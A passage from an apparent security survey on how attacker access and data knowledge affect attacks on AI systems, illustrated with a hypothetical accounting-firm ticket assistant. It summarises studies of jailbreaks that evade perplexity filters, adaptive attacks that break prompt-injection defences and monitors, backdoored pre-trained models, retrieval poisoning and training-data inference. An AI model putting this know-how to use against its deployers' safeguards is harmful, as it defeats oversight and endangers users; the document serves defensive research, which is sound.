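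The filter uses a table of how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. If token b followed token a in 20 of the 1,000 places where a occurred, the table gives b a probability of 2% after a. The filter moves along the message eight tokens at a time and blocks it if any stretch is too improbable. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit so that 99.9% of normal text passes. These are the average success rates:

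| Attack | What it needs from the target | No filter | With the filter, after the attack had adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, the attack by Zou and colleagues | Gradients | 28% | 24% |
| PRS, a random search over tokens | Scores | 89% | 82% |
| AutoDAN, which recombines readable prompts | Scores | 22% | 19% |
| BEAST, which extends the prompt with likely tokens | Scores | 10% | 10% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | Text | 13% | 13% |

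GCG, the only attack that needs the weights, came second to random search with scores, which did more than three times as well on the same models and requests and with the same judge. Two other attacks that used scores did worse than GCG, so access to scores did not guarantee success. The quality of the search method apparently mattered more than the attacker's level of access.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the attacks had different starting points and were allowed different numbers of attempts. PRS began from a handwritten template and could take up to 100,000 steps. PAIR held 20 conversations of three rounds each, or 60 attempts. Its 13% is what a text-only attacker achieved in those 60 attempts, and one who made more might do much better.

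PRS works by raising the probability of a chosen token, but the newest proprietary models no longer reveal token probabilities. For an attacker who works directly on the target, losing these probabilities may therefore be a bigger handicap than not having the weights.

The filter's effect depended on whether the attacker knew about it. It reduced the success rate of the original PRS attack from 89% to zero and that of the original GCG attack from 28% to about 1%. A company that tested the filter only on old attack strings would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. After Boreiko and colleagues adapted PRS to avoid improbable combinations, it succeeded 82% of the time. When they also adapted it to a filter like the one that had stopped most of the attacks by Jain and colleagues, it succeeded 62% of the time on Llama2-7B.

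To compare costs, Boreiko and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations an attack takes, including the work done by any helper models. One pass through a model takes roughly

2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

operations, and a backward pass for gradients takes about twice as many again. Processing 500 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model thus takes about 7 × 10¹² operations. On Llama2-7B and a subset of 50 requests, PRS gave these results:

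| Filter | Success | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Table of token pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama2-7B's own probabilities | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

A data-centre chip that sustains 300 trillion operations a second would need about three minutes for the second row and 13 minutes for the third. Neither time would deter an attacker who has a copy of the model. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the filter that takes more computation mainly gives a false sense of security, because it makes attacks slower to find without making them rarer.

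Counting operations is a good way to compare algorithms, but it measures little of the burden on an outsider, because the provider's machines do most of the arithmetic. The outsider pays API fees, waits for responses and risks losing the account. Boreiko and colleagues point out another limitation, that an attacker who copies a working jailbreak from the internet does no computation. They expect developers to block such copies in newer models.

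A stricter filter could make attacks even harder, but it would also block more ordinary customers' requests. When the limit let only 95% of normal text through, PRS had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama2-7B. Even the lenient version would be hard to use for a firm with Finnish customers. It blocked 69% of test requests in Finnish and 29% in German, against 0.3% in English, because its table was built from mostly English text.

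Boreiko and colleagues also sent strings made on Llama2-7B to larger models. Many of the strings worked on three GPT models, up to GPT-4o. They worked least well on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with thorough safety training whose weights, unlike those of the GPT models, are public. They worked better on another model built from the same base without safety training. Meade and colleagues likewise found that a target's safety training has a lot to do with whether attacks transfer to it.

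### Adaptive attacks on 12 defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the largest test of what a determined attacker can do. The group, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

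The researchers defined three levels of access, in which the attacker can see the model's weights, its scores for all possible tokens, or only the finished text. At every level they assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken and did not study how much computing power that would take.

The experiments used three kinds of automated attack. The first was gradient-based. The second used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model proposed a text, got a score for how well it worked and was trained to propose better ones. The third was a search in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts based on the target's replies and another graded the results.

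| Defence | What it does | Automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's instructions | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
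| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a hidden test still works | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | 76% to 95% |

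The differences in this table can't be attributed to access alone. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and kept the tests from the original papers, so the tasks and the definition of success also vary. Only RPO faced both a gradient attack and another automated attack. The gradient attack had a slightly lower success rate, 96% compared with 98%, which suggests that gradients were no great advantage against RPO but doesn't show how useful they are in general. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text.

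The attacks also don't fit neatly into the three levels. The reinforcement-learning attack calculated its rewards partly from the probability the model gave to the attacker's target text, which an ordinary customer of a model that returns only text cannot see. When the search attack was tested against a filter, it received the filter's confidence score. The firm's dishonest customer would get neither the probability nor the score, and would have to guess from a missing or unhelpful reply whether a filter had affected it.

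The cleanest comparison in the study involves MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a different, harmless instruction and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action again. The comparison varies the attacker's knowledge of the defence, not access to the weights. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attacker's search succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. The attacker could have learned the design from a published paper, and the result fits Kerckhoffs's advice to assume that the enemy knows the system.

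Nasr and colleagues also recorded how many queries the search needed. They used 80 prompt-injection scenarios in which a model works with tools such as email, calendars or a chat service, and allowed up to 800 queries for each. An attack succeeded if the model carried out the attacker's task. With no added defence, these were the results:

| Model | Weights | Success | Median queries to the first success |
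|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Secret | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Secret | 75% | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Public | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Public | 96% | 37 |

The search did not use the weights, and it broke Gemini, whose weights are secret, about as quickly as Llama, whose weights are public. The differences between the models seem to come from their training. GPT-5 Mini was the hardest of the four to break, and the success rate against it was 47% with Spotlighting added. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would raise this figure, but the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The medians leave out scenarios in which the attack never succeeded, so they make the harder models look easier to attack than they are.

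Thirteen queries are few enough that a customer of the accounting firm could send them as strange tickets over a month without attracting much attention. But the attacker in the experiment saw what the model did after every attempt, while the customer would see only a reply, which staff might have edited.

### A contest with more than 500 people

Nasr and colleagues also organised a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. Contestants tried to make a model carry out a harmful task by writing text that a tool would return to it. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could see its reasoning and its tool calls. To win, they also had to leave the user's task intact, a stricter criterion than for the automated attacks.

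In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, including the 29 that the search attack also tried. The search succeeded in 69% of those 29 with up to 800 queries. This comparison favors people because it sets the combined results of hundreds of them against a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

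Some attacks still succeeded against MELON, but far fewer than without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so attackers needed nearly 28 times as many attempts per success on average. That difference matters to an attacker who pays for every attempt or risks a ban, and it gives a company with a strict query limit good reason to want MELON.

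These rates are rough, since contestants differed in skill and may have learned as they went. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), and the defence seems unlikely to have made the model that much weaker.

The add-on filters also interfered with ordinary tasks. Protect AI's filter cut the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. This drawback is relevant to Angell and colleagues' recommendation that developers put more trust in separate filters. They argue that an attacker can build an imitation of a model that shares its weaknesses. A separate filter avoids that problem, but Nasr and colleagues got past all four filters they tested, and conclude that filters are useful mainly against unsophisticated attackers.

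### Attacks on live services

Experiments on a researcher's own computer can make a black-box attack look easier than it is. Earlier papers had claimed success rates above 95% for attacks on image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) ran three well-known attacks on 1,000 images, with 1,000 queries per image, first on a local model and then through a cloud interface. Two did much worse through the cloud interface, and the third succeeded only about 5% of the time in both settings.

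The main reason was that images are processed before they reach the model. A customer usually sends a compressed file, and compression can erase the tiny changes the attack depends on. The service then shrinks the image to the model's input size. Many earlier experiments had added the changes after both steps, which no customer can do. Some had used pixel values outside the permitted range of 0 to 255, which a real service would reject.

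Attacks are also faster and cheaper to run on a local model. A local model can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud service typically takes between half a second and two seconds for each, so 1,000 queries for a single image take between 8 and 33 minutes. Commercial services charged about $1 per 1,000 requests, so repeating the whole experiment on one of them would have cost $1,000 for each attack. Wu and colleagues avoided this by building their own service. Their results therefore show the effect of compression and resizing, but not of any other defences a commercial provider uses.

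Other attacks have worked on commercial services. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, designed attacks for interfaces that limit queries or hide most of the scores, and used one to fool Google Cloud Vision. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates above 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, using an attack that transferred from a surrogate and needed two queries per image. These results conflict less with those of Wu and colleagues than they seem to, because Wu and colleagues tested attacks that refine an input using hundreds of replies from the service, and an attacker with a good surrogate can do that refinement on their own computer.

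Some of this applies to language models. Text normally arrives as the attacker typed it, without an exact equivalent of image compression, but the model rarely sees that text alone. The ticket assistant puts each ticket between the firm's instructions and some old tickets, and it may cut off a long message or remove an email signature. A gibberish string that works only with particular tokens around it could easily fail under these conditions, while a persuasive paragraph would probably still work. A tester who types attacks into a model without this surrounding text and processing makes much the same mistake as one who alters an image after resizing.

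Attackers also have to wait for each response, and the wait is longer when the model reasons before answering or uses tools. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, 13 attempts take less than seven minutes and 800 take almost seven hours. A standard run of the attack by Zou and colleagues tries 256,000 candidate strings, which would take 89 days one after another, so that search is practical only on a machine the attacker controls.

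### Tests by developers and governments

Developers can test their own models with more knowledge than any outsider has. They know the filters and the system prompt, can read scores that customers cannot see, and don't risk being banned. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a report on defending Gemini against indirect prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues cite it as an earlier example of using a language model to search for attacks, and they urge AI companies to go further and give human testers the details of every defence in the system.

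Their own study shows how an insider's position can help. Their reinforcement-learning attack used a proprietary model that had received no safety training, and they gave it the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked. Anyone can read the papers, but a customer cannot rent a proprietary model that lacks safety training. An outsider could instead remove the safety training from an open model, probably with somewhat weaker results.

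As with white-box tests, a successful attack by a well-informed tester does not show how much of the tester's inside knowledge the attack needed. Developers could find out with little extra work by running the same test twice, once with the details of the defence and once without, as Nasr and colleagues did for MELON.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute published one of the few measurements of the human effort these attacks take. The institute has tested leading models since November 2023. Every system it had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly 40-fold, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving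 but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

A 40-fold increase from ten minutes would be 6 hours and 40 minutes. If an expert charges $150 an hour, the cost of a universal jailbreak would have risen from $25 to $1,000. That would discourage someone who is curious, but not a criminal group that can use the jailbreak many times or sell it. The figures are a year old and describe specialists, so a beginner in 2025 would presumably have needed longer. They also measure only the time needed to find the first working jailbreak. Someone who gets it from a friend can use it without any expertise until the developer notices and blocks it.

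### What the weights are worth to an attacker

Most published jailbreaks do not need the target's weights. The 2026 survey *SoK* lists 34 attack methods, and only six of them require white-box access. Three more need a surrogate model, and the other 25 work through the target's ordinary interface. Ten of the 34 do not need to see the target's replies. The list covers methods that researchers have invented and does not show which ones criminals use.

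Lack of access to the weights matters least to attackers who rely on the meaning of their prompts. A person who invents a plausible story, or a language model that rewrites a request after each refusal, would have little use for a gradient. They need feedback and the chance to try again. This group includes the accounting firm's dishonest customer and anyone who hides instructions in a web page for the assistant to find. The firm gains more protection against them from limiting attempts, revealing little in its replies and checking refunds outside the model than from its provider keeping the weights secret.

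Access to the weights helps more when the attack depends on exact tokens. An attacker without the weights who wants a short string that works with many different requests has to search through a huge number of candidates, and each step is slow and reveals little if the interface returns only text. The attacker can search on a surrogate model instead, but must either use tens of thousands of queries to make the surrogate resemble the target or accept that many strings will fail. More queries are needed, or more strings fail, if the target has had thorough safety training or if the developer changes it during the attack.

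Secrecy also helps the defender when the attacker has only one chance. An attacker with a copy of the deployed model can test an attack until it works nearly every time, then send it once. Without a copy, the attacker has to test on something else, and the single attempt may fail because of a filter or a line in the system prompt that the test setup lacked. The tests' predictive value depends on how closely the attacker can reproduce the target's task, including the kinds of messages the target receives and the answers it has learned to give.

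## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows about the task's data

Far fewer experiments vary the attacker's knowledge of the task's data than vary access to the model, and several of the most careful ones used image classifiers or small language models. These experiments still matter for a deployed assistant because its data is often easier to get than its weights.

### Four levels of data knowledge

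Let D be the task's data distribution, here the firm's tickets and their correct categories. The firm's training set S is a sample from D. Auxiliary data is any data the attacker holds that resembles S to some degree.

| Knowledge | What the attacker holds | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact examples | Some or all of S | The former support agent, if the firm trained on the tickets the agent kept |
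| Fresh samples | Other tickets drawn from D | A worker at an outside call centre who answers this week's tickets |
| Related data | Examples from a different distribution, D′ | The rival with its own archive of complaints |
| Description only | No examples | A stranger who reads on the firm's website that an AI assistant sorts its tickets |

An outsider could also get exact examples from a stolen laptop or a badly protected backup. The dishonest customer already has a few, since the firm trains on customers' tickets. Related data is easier to find, because people complain about accounting software in public forums and reviews.

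D′ can differ from D in several ways at once. If the rival's staff file payroll errors under "tax" but the firm files them under "payroll", a surrogate trained on the rival's archive would also learn the rival's filing rules.

The order of the table is only a rough guide to how dangerous an attacker is. Someone who wants to train a surrogate would probably prefer 50,000 of the rival's tickets to five of the firm's own. Fresh samples can also stop matching the training data. If the firm launches a new product in May, tickets from June no longer come from quite the same distribution as the ones it trained on in March, so the call-centre worker now has knowledge of only a related domain.

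### A backdoor prepared without the victim's data

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, directly compared attackers who have exact examples of the task's data with attackers who have only related data. The attacker publishes a model with a hidden backdoor, and a victim downloads it and fine-tunes it for some task. The attacker therefore knows the original weights but never sees the fine-tuned weights.

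The attacker's difficulty is that fine-tuning may erase the backdoor. Let L_P be a loss that is low when the backdoor works, and L_FT the loss that the victim's fine-tuning reduces. One fine-tuning step of size η changes L_P by approximately

−η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where ∇ marks a gradient with respect to the weights. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, L_P rises and the backdoor fades. Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the poisoned model to avoid such conflicts. For this, the attacker has to estimate ∇L_FT, which is easy with the victim's dataset and uncertain without it.

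In the condition they call full data knowledge, the attacker has the whole fine-tuning dataset. In the domain-shift condition, the attacker has only a public dataset for a similar task. They measured the label flip rate, which is the share of texts outside the attacker's chosen class that the fine-tuned model puts into that class once a trigger word is present. These are the results for their strongest method on BERT, a small language model from 2018:

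| Task | Victim's training settings | Full data knowledge | Related data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | Standard | 100% | 100% with each of three datasets |
| Judging film reviews | Larger steps, smaller batches | 63% | 50% to 56% |
| Detecting toxic language | Standard | 100% | 97% and 100% |
| Detecting toxic language | Larger steps, smaller batches | 100% | 82% and 91% |
| Detecting spam | Standard | 58% | 61% |

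This attacker did almost as well on the first two tasks without the exact data. For film reviews, the victim's training settings affected the results more than the attacker's data did.

Poisoning with related data made the filter much worse at ordinary spam detection, so the slightly better spam figures for related data are misleading on their own. A clean filter scored 99.0 on F1, a standard accuracy measure. The score was 98.8 after poisoning with the exact data and 68.8 after poisoning with related data. A company would probably throw away a filter that had become that much worse, which would also remove the backdoor.

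A simpler method depended more on the data. It flipped every label when the attacker had full knowledge of the task's data, but only 14.5% of labels when the attacker used IMDb reviews instead, even though both datasets are about films. With reviews from Yelp and Amazon, it flipped every label. A shared subject is therefore a poor guide to whether related data will be good enough.

Kurita and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs to justify testing an attacker who has full knowledge of the task's data, and they treat the result as an upper bound. Their attack would not currently work on the accounting firm, because the firm gets its model from the provider. It would become relevant if the firm downloaded an open model from an unofficial source.

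### Surrogates trained on a different mixture

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) took up the question of data in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* when they tried to attack commercial models. They needed a surrogate but didn't know what data the companies had used, or in what proportions. Most earlier experiments had avoided this problem by giving the attacker and victim the same dataset.

DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance, meaning how often each class occurs. Attacker and victim can match or differ on each, which gives eight cases. To test them, Alecci and colleagues collected images from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs and men from women. For each task and image source, they trained a model for every combination of three architectures and four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80. They used the resulting 72 models for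 nearly 13,000 tests of 13 attacks.

A difference in architecture between the surrogate and the victim weakened the attacks more than any other factor, and most attacks that relied on a surrogate nearly failed in that case. The best attack, which was designed for transfer, succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases on the task of telling men from women.

Simple edits, such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square, need neither a surrogate nor any data. Alecci and colleagues compared such edits with attacks that used an optimiser, 336 times for each of three tasks. The simple edit did better in 79, 81 and 101 of those comparisons, mostly where the surrogate had the wrong architecture. An attacker with a badly matched surrogate may therefore do no better than someone who knows only what the task is.

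When a victim had trained on data that was 20% one class and 80% the other, it was easy to disguise a member of the rare class as a common one, whatever class balance the attacker had used, but very hard to do the reverse. If this also applied to text, it would help protect the accounting firm from a dishonest customer who wants a routine ticket marked urgent, since urgent tickets are presumably rare. A vandal who wants urgent tickets to go unnoticed would have an easier task than that customer.

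The evidence on dataset source is weaker. Alecci and colleagues report that a mismatch reduces success, but their statistical test compares attacks from Bing to Google with attacks from Google to Bing. Both involve a mismatch, so the test shows that the direction can matter, but not how much success an attacker loses by lacking the victim's source. Their two collections were also very similar because the same people gathered and cleaned both, and two companies' ticket archives would probably differ more.

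They also found that attacks transferred poorly when the victim model was very good at its task. Models that distinguished bikes from motorbikes almost perfectly were the hardest to fool. A ticket assistant may be most vulnerable on pairs of categories it already confuses, though the experiments didn't cover text or tasks with more than two classes.

### What a model reveals about its training data

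Sometimes the attacker wants the data itself. A competitor might want to know what share of the accounting firm's customers are complaining about payroll or are about to cancel. Property inference, which the section on surveys described as an attack on the weights, also has black-box versions that use only a model's outputs.

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, studied an attacker who has to decide which of two possible training sets a model was trained on, for example one with 50% women or one with 20%. The attacker trains many small models on data with each proportion, then checks which group's outputs the target's outputs resemble more. With 50 such models for each proportion, this black-box attack was more accurate on average than the best known white-box attack in nine of 12 settings. An attacker with the weights could use the same method, so the result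 mainly shows that the white-box methods of the time were poor.

Suri and colleagues then removed some of the attacker's other advantages. Accuracy averaged 86.9% when the attacker's models had a learning capacity similar to the target's, and 72.7% when they did not. On census data, it fell from 82.5% to 77.3% when the target returned only a label instead of probabilities. On photographs of celebrities, it fell from 85.3% to 71.0% when the attacker used a ready-made component to process the images and the victim had trained a network from scratch.

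In all of these experiments, the attacker and victim got separate parts of one dataset, so the attacker always had fresh samples from the same distribution as the victim's data. An attacker with data from a different source might do much worse.

Their unit of measurement helps to put such an attack into perspective. It converts the attacker's accuracy ω into the number of records that someone would have to draw directly from the training distribution to do equally well:

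n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log r

If the two candidate proportions are a and b, with a the smaller, r is the larger of a/b and (1 − b)/(1 − a). On census data, the attack distinguished a 50% proportion of women from a 20% proportion with 89.8% accuracy. Here r is the larger of 0.2/0.5 and 0.5/0.8, which is 0.625, and n is about 2.1, meaning the attacker learned about as much as they would from looking at two records.

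The call-centre worker at the accounting firm sees more than two tickets early in a shift and so doesn't need the attack. It is more useful to someone who can query the model but cannot see the firm's tickets, though that person would have to find a good substitute for the tickets.

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on language models by attackers with and without auxiliary data. They fine-tuned three models on conversations between patients and doctors, with women making up 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients. The attacker had to estimate that share.

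The black-box attacker had no data and asked the model to produce medical conversations, then counted how many of the invented patients were women. The grey-box attacker knew the original model, the fine-tuning method and the size of the dataset, and had auxiliary data that matched the target's except in the proportion of women. It trained 35 to 42 models on data with different proportions of women, learned which words became more common as the proportion changed, and looked for those words in the target's output.

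Huang and colleagues also varied how they fine-tuned the target. In question-and-answer training, the model learns only to produce the doctor's reply. In full-conversation training, it also learns to produce the patient's message, which is where a patient's sex usually comes up. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Model | Question-and-answer, no data | Question-and-answer, matched data | Full conversation, no data | Full conversation, matched data |
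|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Always answering 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points, because the true shares were 30%, 50% and 70%. After question-and-answer training, the attacker without data had a larger error than this on all three models. Matched data roughly halved the error on two of them and cut it by about 40% on the third, but on Pythia the error was still barely below 13.3 points.

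When the model was trained on full conversations, auxiliary data did not help the attacker, who could infer the answer from the model's output. On Llama 3, 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below two points, whereas the grey-box attack used about 100,000 texts for each of three prompts.

Matched data also helped little when the attacker had trained on the wrong model. Huang and colleagues repeated the grey-box attack on Llama 1 with an attacker who had trained on Llama 3. After question-and-answer training, the error at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20, the error that answering 50% every time would give.

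The accounting firm's fine-tuning resembles the question-and-answer kind, because the model learns to produce a category from a ticket. That should protect facts about who writes the tickets better than facts about which categories staff choose. In a related test, Huang and colleagues estimated how often conversations concerned mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth. These subjects come up in both the patient's message and the doctor's reply, and the attacker without data did well on mental and digestive disorders even after question-and-answer training.

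They did not try the grey-box attack on these diagnoses because auxiliary data that matched on several properties at once was too difficult to construct. A real attacker would have the same difficulty. The rival's archive differs from the firm's in customers, products and filing rules as well as in the share of payroll complaints, so the rival is much worse equipped than this grey-box attacker.

### Documents planted for unknown questions

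If an assistant retrieves documents, an attacker can influence it by adding a document to the collection it searches. Ben-Tov and Sharif list customer-service records among the collections that outsiders can add to, and at the accounting firm anyone can add to these records by sending a ticket. The planted document is harmless until somebody asks a question that retrieves it, so the relevant knowledge here is what users will ask.

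A typical retriever, the part of the system that finds documents, converts every text into a list of numbers called an embedding and returns the documents whose embeddings have the largest dot product with the question's. An attacker who knows some typical questions can aim for the average of their embeddings. Suppose three refund questions have the embeddings (4, 1), (5, 0) and (3, 2), which average (4, 1). A planted document with the embedding (4, 1) would score 4 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 18 on a new refund question at (4, 2), but only 5 on a password question at (0, 5). The attacker does not need to know the new question's exact wording, as long as it is about refunds.

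Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, made 50 passages using a set of general web questions. They counted a success when at least one passage appeared among the top 20 results. Against a retriever called Contriever, the passages succeeded on 99.4% of new questions of the same kind and 94.1% of questions from a financial collection. The lowest success rate in the other domains was about 70%.

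These passages depended much more on the retriever than on the questions. Zhong and colleagues needed the retriever's weights to make the passages, and those made for one retriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on another, even a closely related one. They had no effect on BM25, an older search method that matches words. The other retrievers were also harder to attack, and 50 passages worked against four of them on only 19% to 81% of new questions of the same kind.

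Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, later examined nine retrievers and found that Contriever was unusually vulnerable. The 94.1% is therefore a poor guide to how well such attacks generalise. Their own experiments, also with access to the retriever's weights, give the attacker three amounts of knowledge about the questions:

| What the attacker knows | Result |
|---|---|
| The exact question | The planted passage consistently came first |
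| The subject, with some sample questions | Passages amounting to 0.0001% of the collection or less reached the top results for most questions |
| Only a broad sample of questions on all sorts of subjects | Possible, but the attacker had to plant a relatively large share of passages |

In a collection of a million documents, 0.0001% is a single document. Knowing the subject is therefore enough for an attacker who has the retriever's weights. Ben-Tov and Sharif defend the assumption that the attacker has these weights by noting that many products use open retrievers, which include some of the best. A firm that keeps its language model behind an API may well use a retriever that anyone can download.

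Papers that assume the attacker cannot see the weights often still make the generous assumption that the attacker knows the target questions. *ToxicRAG* (2026) has an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever or the language model but knows every target question in advance. The paper describes this setting as black-box with respect to the system's components, "not as knowledge-free". The attacker in *Confundo* (2026) cannot even query the system but still works from a fixed list of target questions.

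In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) compared the assumptions behind 12 earlier attacks of this type. Six needed the exact question, and five others needed its topic. Seven of the 12 needed gradients. The attacker in their experiments starts from one public document, has surrogate models invent questions that different kinds of reader might ask about it, and rewrites the document to suit those questions. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on real questions that the attacker had not seen, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks across three retrievers and three language models.

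That is close to the case where the attacker has only a description of the task, except that the attacker chooses the document and so knows which facts the questions will be about. This is realistic for someone spreading a false claim about a company, because anyone who has a subject in mind can guess at the questions.

In some cases, an attacker can realistically know even the exact question. If the dishonest customer plants misleading text in one ticket and asks for a refund in a later one, they know the question because they write it themselves. An attacker who wants to mislead other customers has to predict what they will write.

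### Counting poisoned examples

Unlike planting text in a searchable collection, data poisoning changes what the model learns. Researchers used to express the poisoner's power as a share of the training data, as in most of the papers Grosse and colleagues reviewed.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoning needed for a backdoor should be measured by the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly the same. The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share needed fell by a similar factor. They saw the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

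Suppose, for illustration, that 200 planted tickets, or 0.3% of the 65,000 the firm receives in three months, were enough to create a backdoor in its assistant. If the firm received ten times as many tickets, an attacker who needed a fixed share of them would have to write 2,000. An attacker who needed a fixed number would still have to write only 200, and would not have to know how many tickets the firm trains on.

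Needing only a few examples does not make the attack easy, because staff still choose the category of every ticket. Rando and colleagues also point out that later stages of training can overwrite poison planted in an earlier one. Kurita and colleagues built backdoors that survived later training, but they designed them specifically to do so.

### Membership tests with the wrong comparison group

An attacker can run a membership-inference test only on text they already have, so the attack requires some knowledge of the data. The former support agent could test whether the firm had trained on a particular customer's complaint, but a stranger without any tickets could not run the test.

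Cilloni, Fleming and Walter (2023), in *Privacy Threats in Stable Diffusion Models*, describe the standard test as a game. The defender draws a training set from a data distribution D, trains a model on it, and flips a coin. The attacker receives an example from the training set if the coin lands heads, or an unused example from D if it lands tails. The attacker may query the model and draw any number of further samples from D, and must then say how the coin landed.

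Assuming unlimited samples is generous to the attacker. According to Cilloni and colleagues, the researchers who introduced such attacks on classifiers proposed three alternatives that require less. An attacker could generate data by querying the target, construct it from statistics about the population, or use a noisy copy of the real training data. The first requires only access to the model, while the last is close to having the exact training examples.

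The game also assumes that both examples come from D. If they come from different distributions, an attacker can win without querying the model. Suppose the firm trained on tickets from January to March, and a researcher uses tickets from July to September as the examples from outside the training set. The firm renamed its product in May, and 60% of the later tickets mention the new name. A rule could label a ticket "not in the training set" if it contains the new name and "in the training set" otherwise. It would get all of the early tickets and 60% of the later ones right, which is 80% overall if there are equal numbers of each.

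A membership test that detects the same difference would also look impressive, and the researcher might conclude that the model leaks its training data. Rando and colleagues warn that this has happened with language models. Developers rarely publish their training data, so some researchers gathered texts afterwards to serve as non-members. The results were misleading because these texts did not come from the same distribution as the training data. One safeguard is to run a classifier that has no access to the model on the same examples. The test's success is evidence of a leak only to the extent that it outperforms this classifier.

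Collecting better texts does not fully solve the problem for a general-purpose model. Rando and colleagues explain that training sets for such models cover much of the internet and may contain the same passage many times in slightly different forms. A model may learn the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and encyclopedia articles without training on the novel. In their view, a held-out test set from the same distribution "no longer really exists" for these models. It is also unclear what "fresh samples" would mean for an attacker when the model's task is to answer any question.

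A narrow product's data may still have a clear distribution. The accounting firm could set aside a random 10% of its 65,000 tickets before each round of fine-tuning. These tickets would be a fair comparison group because they would come from the same weeks, products and customer base as the rest. The firm should keep all of a customer's tickets on the same side of the split. Otherwise a complaint might be in the training set while the customer's almost identical follow-up counted as unseen.

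The split would cover only the firm's own fine-tuning. The firm could not use it to tell whether the provider had trained the original model on a complaint that the customer also posted in a public forum. But fine-tuning poses the greatest risk to the firm because it uses private tickets. Smith and colleagues add that language models are most likely to memorise the examples they were trained on last.

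To measure other risks, the firm's test team could train one surrogate on the same reserved tickets to represent an attacker with fresh samples, a second on public complaints about accounting software, and a third on tickets that a language model wrote from a description of the task. If the team ran the same attack with each surrogate, the differences in success would come mostly from the data.

### A risk estimate

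The figures below are invented to illustrate the results such tests might give for an attack on the firm's refund process. For simplicity, they leave out attackers with fresh samples.

| Attacker's data | Chance that the attack succeeds | Share of attackers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact examples | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Related data | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| No data | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.24, so an attacker picked at random from this group would succeed 24% of the time, compared with 80% for the best-informed attacker. A firm that looked only at the worst case would overestimate the average attacker's chances by a factor of more than three.

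The average success rate is the right number for some decisions, such as how much money to reserve for fraud. It is less reassuring if a single success does serious damage, because with ten independent attackers drawn from the same group, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%.

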